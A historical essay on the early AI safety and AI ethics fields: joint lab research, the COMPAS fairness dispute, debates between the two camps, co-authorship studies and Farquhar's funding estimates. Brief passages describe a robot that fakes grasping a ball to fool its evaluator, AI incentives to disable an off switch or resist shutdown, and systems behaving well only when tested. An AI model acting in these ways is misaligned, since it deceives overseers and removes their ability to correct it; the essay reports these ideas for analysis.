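The best evidence that OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on safety is a method they developed jointly in 2017. Paul Christiano, who had moved to OpenAI from Berkeley, worked on it with Leike, Amodei, Legg and others. A person watches pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the first program's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Nobody knew how to write a good reward for that movement by hand.

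This was progress on scalable oversight, and it needed people who were very good at training neural networks. MIRI had no such group at the time, and a university would have found it hard to hire one. Companies later used descendants of the method to make chatbots helpful and polite. That made the chatbots much easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether the work did more to reduce danger or to speed up AI development. OpenAI immediately reported a weakness in the method. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

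Technology companies drew researchers away from the independent groups to some extent. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, which exceeded MIRI's total spending in 2015. FHI lost Leike, and Krakovna might otherwise have gone to a university. But FHI still grew in 2016, and the people who left kept working on safety, so the field lost their independence more than their labour. An academic who thought a laboratory was being reckless could say so the same day, whereas DeepMind researchers told Hodson that they needed several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper, partly because the company did not want to frighten the public about AGI.

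Commercial pressure was mild while the companies had little to sell. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and OpenAI was funded by donations. The pressure grew as the companies took in more money. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These complaints come from people who left, though Leike had jointly led the research he thought the company was neglecting.

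OpenAI is the hardest company to judge. Altman had argued that AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should build it. If he was right that it was coming anyway, a second laboratory with safety researchers on its staff was probably a gain for safety. But the founders' emails show them raising salaries and looking for billions of dollars in order to beat DeepMind, which must have brought the technology closer. People who worried about AI had helped to pay for both laboratories. When Leike left OpenAI, he joined Anthropic, where he could still work on the largest models, instead of returning to a university.

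## Who studied AI's present social effects, and how far did they work apart?

While MIRI and FHI worried about AI that did not yet exist, other researchers studied software already used to help judges set bail, sort job applications and direct drivers. Most of the best-known groups doing this work were in New York or around Boston. Some of their members thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. In 2016 the two camps still met quite often, and some of their members wrote guidelines together. By the 2020s, specialists in each field mostly wrote papers with others in the same field.

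### Two meanings of a fair score

In May 2016 ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Among people in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the program had labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS answered that a given score meant much the same for everyone, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

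Both could be right. Suppose a program scores two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| People the program labels high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 36 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| People who won't reoffend but get the label anyway | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, so the score meets the company's standard of fairness. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get the label as those in the other group, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica complained about. That September, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that no score can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

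Better programming can't remove this conflict, so somebody has to decide which errors matter more. The crime figures are doubtful too, because they record arrests and the police don't patrol every district equally. Lawyers and sociologists have as much to contribute to these questions as programmers do, and the new organisations employed all three.

### AI Now, Data & Society and the engineers

Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised the AI Now symposium in New York in July 2016. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society lists the White House and New York University's Information Law Institute as the hosts. The organisers limited the subject to the next five to ten years and concentrated on inequality, labour, health care and ethics. They wanted the government to make clear that computer-crime and copyright laws did not forbid research into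 whether AI systems discriminate. For example, a researcher who created fake profiles to test whether a website showed women worse job adverts might be breaking the site's terms of use, and in 2016 it was unclear whether that was also a crime.

Crawford and Whittaker opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. It studied rights, labour, bias, and safety in critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids. In its report that autumn, AI Now urged public agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education to stop using AI systems that outsiders could not examine. The institute later left the university. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022. Under Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, AI Now has concentrated on the power of the largest AI companies.

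Data & Society, an independent research institute that the social scientist danah boyd founded in New York, studied how people live and work with automated systems. Its researcher Alex Rosenblat interviewed Uber drivers and read their online forums. Uber called the drivers independent, but she found that it managed them through its app much as a boss would. For example, they had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, without knowing the passenger's destination.

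Madeleine Clare Elish, also of Data & Society, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the way a human operator may take the blame when an automated system fails, even with very little control over it, and so protect the manufacturer. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If an autopilot hands a plane back to its crew moments before an accident, investigators may still call it pilot error. TFS favoured keeping people responsible for important decisions, which could easily have this effect.

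The engineers' association IEEE began its own initiative on ethical design in April 2016. More than a hundred people contributed to the first draft of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design*, which came out that December. The draft had chapters on personal data, law and autonomous weapons, and another on general AI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of FLI chaired the committee for that chapter, so people from both safety organisations helped write one of the period's main documents on AI ethics.

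The initiative also led to formal technical standards, but slowly. The standard on algorithmic bias appeared in 2025, about eight years after work on it began. Companies can ignore such standards unless a law or contract requires compliance.

In January 2017 the Knight Foundation and other donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, worth $27 million and based at the MIT Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center. Reid Hoffman, who was also backing OpenAI, gave $10 million, as did the Omidyar Network.

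The Media Lab was already studying what people want from machines through its well-known Moral Machine website, which showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked whom it should hit. In a related study, most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley proposed machines that would infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Such a machine would infer different preferences from what people recommended than from what they bought.

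Joi Ito, who directed the Media Lab and helped start the fund, resigned in September 2019 after reports that the lab had concealed donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in Ito's AI ethics group, then argued in The Intercept that technology companies had encouraged talk of "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. AI safety researchers later faced a very similar accusation.

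### The White House in 2016

The Obama administration held four public workshops on AI between May and July 2016. One, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control, and the last was the AI Now symposium, about AI's present social effects. The White House was therefore treating both subjects as parts of one inquiry.

The series began at the University of Washington's law school in Seattle, where GeekWire reported a full auditorium. Much of the discussion was about who is to blame when a machine does harm. Oren Etzioni, the Seattle researcher who later polled his colleagues on superintelligence, thought that "my robot did it" was no excuse. In *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party*, Harris (2016) reported that Ed Felten, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, did not think the government was anywhere near regulating AI broadly. Felten said the challenge was to keep AI "safe,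 controllable, and predictable". FLI could have described its own concerns in the same words, but Felten was talking about software that government departments were already encountering.

In October a committee of the National Science and Technology Council published the administration's main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It used the cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to explain how a system could do damage while pursuing its goal. The committee agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

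The committee argued that the right policies for the next few years would be almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. It said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund long-term research, which would also prepare it for anything worse. The committee also wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI, and companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one.

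This plan is sensible if general AI is decades away, because officials will have time to notice that they were wrong. It is much less sensible if progress is fast, because the two sets of policies then differ. A rule that lets defendants challenge their risk scores does not help a government decide whether a company should train a system that its engineers might lose control of. Companies also had no legal duty to report milestones, and President Obama left office three months later.

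Obama took the long-term question fairly lightly, joking in a conversation with Ito for *Wired* that somebody should stay close to the power cord. The Berkeley researchers' off-switch game shows why that might not be enough, since an AI system can have an incentive to disable its off switch.

Felten presented the report at Harvard Kennedy School that November. Ramachandran, in *Leaders Discuss Future of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that TFS organised the event with the school's Belfer Center, and that an IBM manager, an MIT professor and Nicolas Miailhe also spoke. Miailhe said TFS wanted to ask how to govern technology, not regulate it. Like CFI in Cambridge, TFS was interested in both present and future AI, and the administration's emphasis suited it well.

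### A day at Harvard Law School

On 19 February 2016, 22 people met at Harvard Law School to discuss AI's effects on society. The convenors were Max Tegmark of FLI, his fellow MIT physicist Marin Soljačić, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Viktoriya Krakovna and Richard Mallah also came from FLI. The other participants included the labour economist David Autor, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and Bonnie Docherty of Harvard's human rights clinic. According to Bates's *Computers Gone Wild*, the meeting had one session each on labour and finance, algorithms in the law, autonomous weapons, and human-level AI.

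The finance session dealt with flash crashes. One participant mentioned a librarian who had lost half her retirement savings in three minutes. The group knew that such crashes happen when technical flaws and manipulation coincide, but nobody could fully explain them, and some were surprised that they didn't happen more often. Because finance changes quickly and affects so many people, participants thought it was a good place to look for problems that AI would later cause elsewhere. They discussed time limits on trading as a possible remedy.

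In the session on the law, participants worried about bias in programs that help decide bail and parole, but saw no easy way to remove it. If a programmer deletes race from the data, the program may infer it from other facts, such as an address. Deleting criminal records would remove the effects of biased policing, but would also stop the program from treating repeat offenders more severely, as judges do. Some pointed out that a fair program could still produce unfair results if rich districts refused to use it. Others answered that human judges are biased too, and that a program would at least be consistent. The group preferred a program that advised judges and explained its reasoning, although some feared that a judge with no other information would simply follow it.

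Participants disagreed more clearly about autonomous weapons, including whether the danger was that the weapons were too clever or too stupid to obey the laws of war. Almost everyone wanted governments to negotiate a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. One participant opposed any restriction on AI development, and another wanted the United States to give up research on such weapons whatever other countries did. A third could not choose between an American ban and international negotiations, and was counted as a vote for each. Opponents of a ban argued that terrorists and other armed groups would ignore it. Supporters replied that without a ban, an arms race would make the weapons cheap enough for those groups to buy easily.

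The final session began with a presentation on research that FLI had funded. Participants disagreed widely about when, or whether, human-level AI would arrive. Some doubted that a machine could escape its makers' control. Others answered that a general system learns new tasks instead of following fixed instructions, and might resist being switched off or gather resources to finish a task. Another participant said that much simpler programs can also be dangerous once people release them, and suggested applying some of the proposed controls to existing systems.

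That suggestion concerned the main dispute between the two camps, yet it came up in an ordinary discussion with no sign of hostility. But the participants were mostly Boston academics whom the convenors knew. Nobody from Data & Society was on the list, and AI Now did not exist yet. The meeting shows that people worried about superintelligence could work through questions of bias and employment with lawyers and economists, but it is weaker evidence of how they got on with their sharpest critics.

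### Did distant risks distract from present ones?

Crawford had argued against the Future of Life Institute's priorities in a June 2016 *New York Times* article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called the hand-wringing about an existential threat a distraction from discrimination in software that people were already using. That October she and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in *Nature* that researchers lacked agreed methods for studying how AI systems affected the people around them. Calo knew the other camp, and he appears near Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky in the group photograph from the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

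The argument is that money, talent and public attention are limited, so giving more of them to a speculative danger leaves less for harms that have already happened. Those harms fall mostly on people with little power, such as defendants who can't afford a good lawyer. On this view, these people have to wait for justice until wealthier people have dealt with a catastrophe that may never come.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also describe engineers' complaint that ethicists' demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a program. COMPAS shows that this is only partly fair, because ProPublica and the company both had standards precise enough to calculate. The difficulty was choosing between them.

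Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford wrote two replies to the distraction argument. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave of CFI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER argued that near-term and long-term work depend on each other. Methods for explaining a program's decisions are useful to a defendant now and could help engineers find dangerous plans in a more capable system later. The laws and institutions governments create for present systems will probably also shape how they deal with future ones.

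Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI went further in 2020 and questioned the categories. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they pointed out that people who call a problem "long-term" may mean any of four things:

- It involves AI much more capable than today's.
- Its effects will last far into the future.
- It is speculative, with little evidence so far.
- Its effects would be extreme.

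Discussions of superintelligence often link advanced AI with long-lasting effects, but either can occur without the other. A dictator who uses ordinary face recognition to stay in power could harm a country for generations. A future program might surpass every human translator and cause no harm more serious than putting translators out of work. People who argue about "long-term" risks may therefore think they disagree about whether the future matters when they actually disagree about the evidence.

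COMPAS supports the claim that the problems overlap. Its designers wanted to predict crime but had to use arrests, which are easier to measure, and this is a mild case of the value alignment problem. The remedies overlap less. Outsiders can check a bail program by comparing its scores with what defendants later did, but that wouldn't be enough for a system that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

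Two fields that share problems can still compete for money, so the replies don't fully answer the original complaint. But there is little evidence that the competition did any harm. The $27 million fund was nearly four times what FLI gave out in its 2015 competition, so donors had not lost interest in present harms. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at major conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made the participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation.

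An experiment with headlines can't show how officials or foundations would have spent their time, and a minister who spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for welfare software. But there is now fairly good evidence against the strongest form of the charge, that people stop caring about present harms when they hear about distant ones.

Some philosophers would prefer to drop the distinction. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, Crawford was a safety researcher. An advantage of the broad definition is that it makes people compare projects on their merits. But a donor who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction would still need a term for research on that risk.

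### How far apart were they?

Ethics researchers had two regular conferences of their own from 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and the other on AI, ethics and society. AI safety researchers still had no independent conference in 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), and met at workshops attached to the big machine learning conferences.

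Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who wrote papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Authors whose papers used only one set of terms counted as safety or ethics specialists, and everyone else counted as mixed.

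Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one field. Their separate figures are 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The total is higher than both because a link between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist counts once in the total but is included in both separate figures. For every such link, the separate figures imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or about 83%, are inside a single field. The 83.1% figure therefore leaves out the mixed authors, who were 51% of the authors.

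The result for the specialists is still striking, because only about half of their links would have stayed within one field if they had chosen partners at random. But slightly more than half of the regular authors were not specialists in this sense. A single stray keyword may have put some of them in that group, so the true amount of mixing is hard to judge.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two fields is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers who have many co-authors, as happens in most sciences. Their evidence on distance is better, since only 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under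 random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. Words such as "injustice", "recourse" and "disparity" appeared mainly in ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" in safety papers. But both fields wrote about explaining AI decisions, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems that fail when conditions change. They often studied different sides of the same problem. For example, when a system is given unfamiliar data, safety researchers usually ask how much worse it performs, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes unfair to some groups.

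The abstracts also became more alike over the years, mostly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making prose more similar. They also relied on one person's judgement to sort all the abstracts by subject. They counted every paper from the two ethics conferences as an ethics paper, so any safety research published there would make the fields look closer than they were.

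Neither study can show how separate people were in 2016, because the ethics conferences had not started and several of the organisations were only months old. The records of that year suggest what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence, in which groups share a venue but keep to their own subjects. In IEEE's guidelines, for example, people from MIRI and FLI wrote a chapter on superintelligence, while other people wrote the chapter on personal data.

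### An outsider's study of the safety community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying AI safety researchers as a community with its own customs. Ahmed had previously worked at AI Now. She said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his company collapsed and he was convicted of fraud.

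In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and her colleagues examined four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these reinforce one another. A student who reads *Superintelligence* may join a campus group, take career advice from effective altruists and get a job at an AI company, then post research on a forum where the next student finds it. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take their shared assumptions with them.

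Ahmed told Overthink that much of the research appeared on web forums without peer review, and that people built on it very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. She also described a growing set of institutions, including the community's own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation should publish its evidence in a form that outsiders can check and challenge.

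The personal ties in FLI's 2015 competition and the difficulty of judging MIRI's mathematics suggest that much of this fits the earlier period. Journalists have since made similar observations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who escaped the drawbacks of universities may also have lost some of the benefits.

This method is limited because researchers who start with an effective altruist's grants will mostly find people close to effective altruism. But Russell's group at Berkeley published at ordinary conferences, and FLI funded Thomas Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who were established professors before AI safety became popular. Ahmed and her colleagues also deliberately left out the AI ethics community, which has its own conferences, funders and shared beliefs. Without comparing the two communities, we can't tell which of these features are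 unique to AI safety.

### The charge of inherited ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a much stronger accusation. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google forced her out, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the older movements aimed to improve human beings with technology and spread into space, and the newer ones aim to reason better, do the most good and protect the far future.

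Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century British and American eugenics and supply much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" to avoid being held accountable. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

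The historical record supports some of this. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both he and Yudkowsky had taken part in the Extropians' email list. MIRI's original aim was to hasten the singularity. Effective altruists later provided much of the field's money. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. He says Oxford investigated and concluded that he did not hold racist views.

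The evidence that AI safety organisations as a whole inherited one ideology is much weaker. Russell came to the subject from mainstream AI research. Miailhe was mostly interested in jobs and government. Thousands of people with no connection to any of the seven movements signed FLI's 2015 letter. The fear is also older than most of those movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener.

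The claim about accountability is more convincing for companies than for charities. DeepMind promised an ethics board and then kept its members' names secret. But MIRI, a charity, wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which is closer to Gebru and Torres's own recommendation than to the AI companies' plans. Treating the builders and their opponents as one movement hides their most important practical disagreement, which is whether to build superintelligence at all.

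Ozy Brennan makes a similar point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that people such as Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most of the public, including that AI will soon transform the world. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, such as those about voting and free speech, and nobody considers them one party. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would make it a priority, whatever their philosophy.

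Whether Brennan is right depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of research even if future generations counted for nothing. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected deaths would be eight, and only someone who gave enormous weight to people not yet born would put AI ahead of malaria. The median researcher in the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Critics can make a serious argument that this figure is far too high, but the history of transhumanism isn't enough to decide the question.

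## Who paid for the work, and how large was it?

AI safety received little money in the mid-2010s, either from effective altruists, whose funding critics often point to, or from anyone else. According to the most detailed estimate, organisations spent about $1.75 million on the field in 2014 and $6.56 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, the best-known technical teams had only about a dozen full-time researchers in total. A few people who had made fortunes in technology paid for much of the work, so the arrival or departure of a single donor made a large difference.

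### How Sebastian Farquhar counted

Sebastian Farquhar's estimate appeared in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, posted on 1 February. AI Impacts (2017) reposted it later that month. Farquhar gave a total for each year. The split in this table, in millions of dollars, comes from adding up his figures for each organisation.

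| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Training in reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Farquhar's total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
| Growth in the total | | 87% | 100% | 60% |

He called the 2017 forecast a very loose guess, since nobody had asked the new centres how fast they could hire. The separate figures for that year add up to about $10.1 million, which doesn't quite match his total.

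Farquhar included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Some described themselves that way, and people in the field pointed him to others. When only some of an organisation's projects qualified, he counted a corresponding share of its budget. For example, if four of an institute's ten similarly sized projects were about AI, he would count $400,000 of a $1 million budget.

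He also tried to record money in the year of the work it funded, which can be long after a donor announces the grant. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI, about $5.6 million, was nearly as large as his total for the whole field in 2016. But CHAI accounts for only $50,000 of that total because it had just opened.

Companies did not publish budgets for safety research, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each person spent on it. He then estimated the cost of a full-time researcher at $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing power. His figure of $1 million for DeepMind in 2016 is therefore equivalent to three or four full-time researchers.

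He left out near-term AI policy because he wanted to know how people worried about superintelligence were setting their priorities, and what they might be neglecting. For the same reason, he left out computer scientists who worked on checking or explaining programs but had no interest in existential risk. Some of their results might be useful, but he found it hard to judge which ones, and hard to get the researchers' budgets.

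This choice has a large effect on the answer. The estimate omits AI Now, Data & Society and The Future Society. The $27 million fund for AI ethics and governance that donors announced in January 2017 was about four times Farquhar's total for 2016. His total is a reasonable estimate of spending on preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence, but it would be a very poor estimate of all spending on making AI reliable or fair.

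### Where the money went

Technical research received 54% of the money in 2014 and 71% in 2016, while strategy's share fell from 46% to 23%. Outreach got less than 3% in 2016. Farquhar thought strategy had fallen behind because it was harder to say what the work required or how to train people for it, and he suggested a master's course or doctoral programme. He worried that officials would lack advice on long-term questions and that nobody would keep research teams in touch with each other. He thought organisations did little outreach because they were afraid of describing the problem in a way that made matters worse.

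The split between technical research and strategy is rough, because Farquhar counted MIRI's whole core budget as technical research and all of FHI's as strategy, although Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans were doing technical work at FHI. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his separate figures imply 61%. Most of that increase came from the Strategic AI Research Centre, which FHI ran with Cambridge, and from small FLI grants.

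Four groups spent about two-thirds of the money in 2016: MIRI ($1.75 million), FHI together with the Strategic AI Research Centre ($1.2 million), DeepMind ($1 million) and OpenAI ($450,000). Most of the rest went to FLI's grant winners, typically professors who spent between $10,000 and $130,000 that year on one project. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but he gave figures for only about 33. That count of more than 50 may mislead newcomers, because most participants had one small grant.

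### Does the estimate hold up?

Farquhar's total for 2014 can be compared with other figures because it covers only MIRI and FHI. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives contributions of $1,237,557. FHI's budget was about £700,000 a year, or roughly $1.15 million at the time, according to notes of an April 2014 conversation published on Open Philanthropy's website (2014). The two figures add up to about $2.4 million, which is $650,000 more than Farquhar's total.

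Both halves of the gap have ordinary explanations. Farquhar counted the $950,000 MIRI spent, but MIRI had raised about $290,000 more. He also counted only $800,000 for FHI, about 70% of its budget, and FHI worked on subjects other than AI. The FHI figure covers a slightly earlier period, so an exact match is not expected. He missed a few very small groups, such as GCRI, which spent $98,000 across all its subjects in 2015.

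The company figures are less reliable. Farquhar estimates that OpenAI spent $150,000 on safety in 2015, half the yearly cost of one researcher, but Brockman and Sutskever only announced OpenAI on 11 December. His estimate of $1 million for DeepMind in 2016 has a similar problem. He based it loosely on one established researcher and three new ones, and noted that most of the team had joined at the very end of the year. If the three new researchers each worked for two months, the team did one and a half years of work, which would cost $450,000 at his rate of $300,000 per researcher per year.

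The growth rate depends most on FLI's grants. FLI awarded about $7 million in July 2015. Because universities take months to process a grant, Farquhar assumed that the winners spent none of it that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that assumption, they spent about $2.6 million in 2016, or 39% of all spending that year.

That is only a rough check on FLI's share, because Farquhar's percentages describe the grants as a whole, and individual projects could run much faster or slower. He also seems to have left out some winners, including the projects on autonomous weapons and legal liability, which fits his decision to exclude near-term policy. The FLI-funded projects he did include, among them the Strategic AI Research Centre, add up to about $2.25 million, or 34%. This total may count some money twice, because Farquhar has a separate entry of $90,000 for MIRI's main FLI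 grant, which MIRI's own budget of $1.75 million may already include. He admitted that with so much regranting he might not have caught every case of double counting.

Farquhar's assumption that nobody spent FLI money in 2015 is also doubtful. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) records $166,943 from FLI that year, about half of what MIRI expected from its FLI grants over three years. MIRI may not have spent the money that year, but it had no university administration to wait for. If FLI's grant winners together spent $700,000 in 2015 that Farquhar assigned to 2016, the field grew by 47% in 2016 instead of doubling.

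Spending certainly grew. FLI-funded work accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in 2016 and the three companies for most of the rest, while the combined core budgets of MIRI and FHI hardly changed. But the apparent doubling each year depends on guesses about when professors spent their grants. Nearly a quarter of the increase Farquhar forecast for 2017 came from counting more of the spending of an existing organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which had recently decided to concentrate more on AI. He counted $40,000 for the Center in 2016 and $1 million in 2017, although it had already spent $920,000 in 2015.

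### One researcher changes jobs

Spending is a poor measure of effort when people move between employers that pay very differently. If a researcher who costs a charity $75,000 a year moves to DeepMind, costs $300,000 there and continues the same project, total annual spending rises by $225,000 for the same work, assuming the charity leaves the post empty. Four such moves would add $900,000, more than a quarter of the growth Farquhar found in 2016.

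Several important researchers left MIRI, FHI and FLI for companies in this period. Farquhar warned that this could make the field's growth look larger than it was, because the cost of a researcher who had been living on a small grant might rise about tenfold. He added that the researcher might conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind, in which case the higher figure would be fair, but nobody had a way to measure that.

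The effect depends on how much the charity saves when a researcher leaves. MIRI's budget of $1.75 million divided by its seven research fellows is $250,000 each, not far below Farquhar's figure for the cost of a company researcher. But that budget also covers rent, administration, workshops and part-time collaborators, most of which MIRI would still pay for if one fellow left.

It therefore helps to count people as well. These are Farquhar's figures for technical safety researchers at the end of 2016:

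| Organisation | Researchers (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 to 4 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Google Brain | 0.5 to 1.5 |

"Full-time equivalent" means two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The company figures come from conversations and hiring news, and DeepMind had not confirmed its number. The table also leaves out FHI's technical staff and the professors with FLI grants. Even so, MIRI had the largest team, which had grown from one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 to six by the end of 2015. The field was still small enough that one good hire could noticeably change its size.

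No count of spending in the years since uses Farquhar's method throughout. Rice's *AI Watch* gives a rough sense of scale. In June 2024 it listed 155 organisations, along with 627 jobs and other positions that people had started in 2016 and 931 that they had started in 2021. These numbers are much less precise than Farquhar's. OpenAI alone accounts for 363 people, many of them with no role in safety, and the list includes organisations that have closed. Most positions also have no end date, so the list can't show how many people were working in any one year.

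### The people who paid

Before 2015 the largest donors were mostly technology investors and entrepreneurs who already knew the people they were funding. The Thiel Foundation, Peter Thiel's charity, gave MIRI about $250,000 in 2014, a fifth of its contributions. The foundation gave $100,000 of this as matching money, to encourage others to donate the same amount. Jaan Tallinn and two others gave $200,000 on the same terms. Jed McCaleb, a programmer who had made money in cryptocurrency, gave $526,316 in 2013 and about $105,000 in 2014. According to MIRI, his first gift let it expand its research sooner than planned.

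Thiel, who had provided a fifth of MIRI's income, stopped giving in 2015. MIRI still raised $1,584,109 that year, 28% more than the year before, thanks to new donors. One anonymous person gave $219,000, FLI's grants brought in $166,943, and at least $137,023 came through Raising for Effective Giving, which encourages poker players and others to donate. MIRI was fortunate that interest in AI safety was rising that year.

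FHI had more conventional backers, but its income was also precarious. Two large projects supplied over 80% of its money in 2014. One was due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, and FHI had no guaranteed grants after that. Its Oxford Martin School funding also ended in 2015.

Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in January 2015 was nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. He then became one of the main backers of OpenAI, whose donors said they had committed $1 billion. Tallinn remained an important donor, and in 2017 he funded the new grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Timelines Wiki.

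Open Philanthropy soon became more important than any of them. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It helped fund FLI's competition in 2015 and paid to start CHAI in 2016. In March 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

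That same month it made a grant to FHI, which had an income of about £1 million a year. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1,327,000, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). This meant FHI could operate for about 16 months without new money, instead of four. The much larger donation of 2018 was the biggest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). If FHI received the whole donation over three years, it would get more than four times its 2017 income each year from one source.

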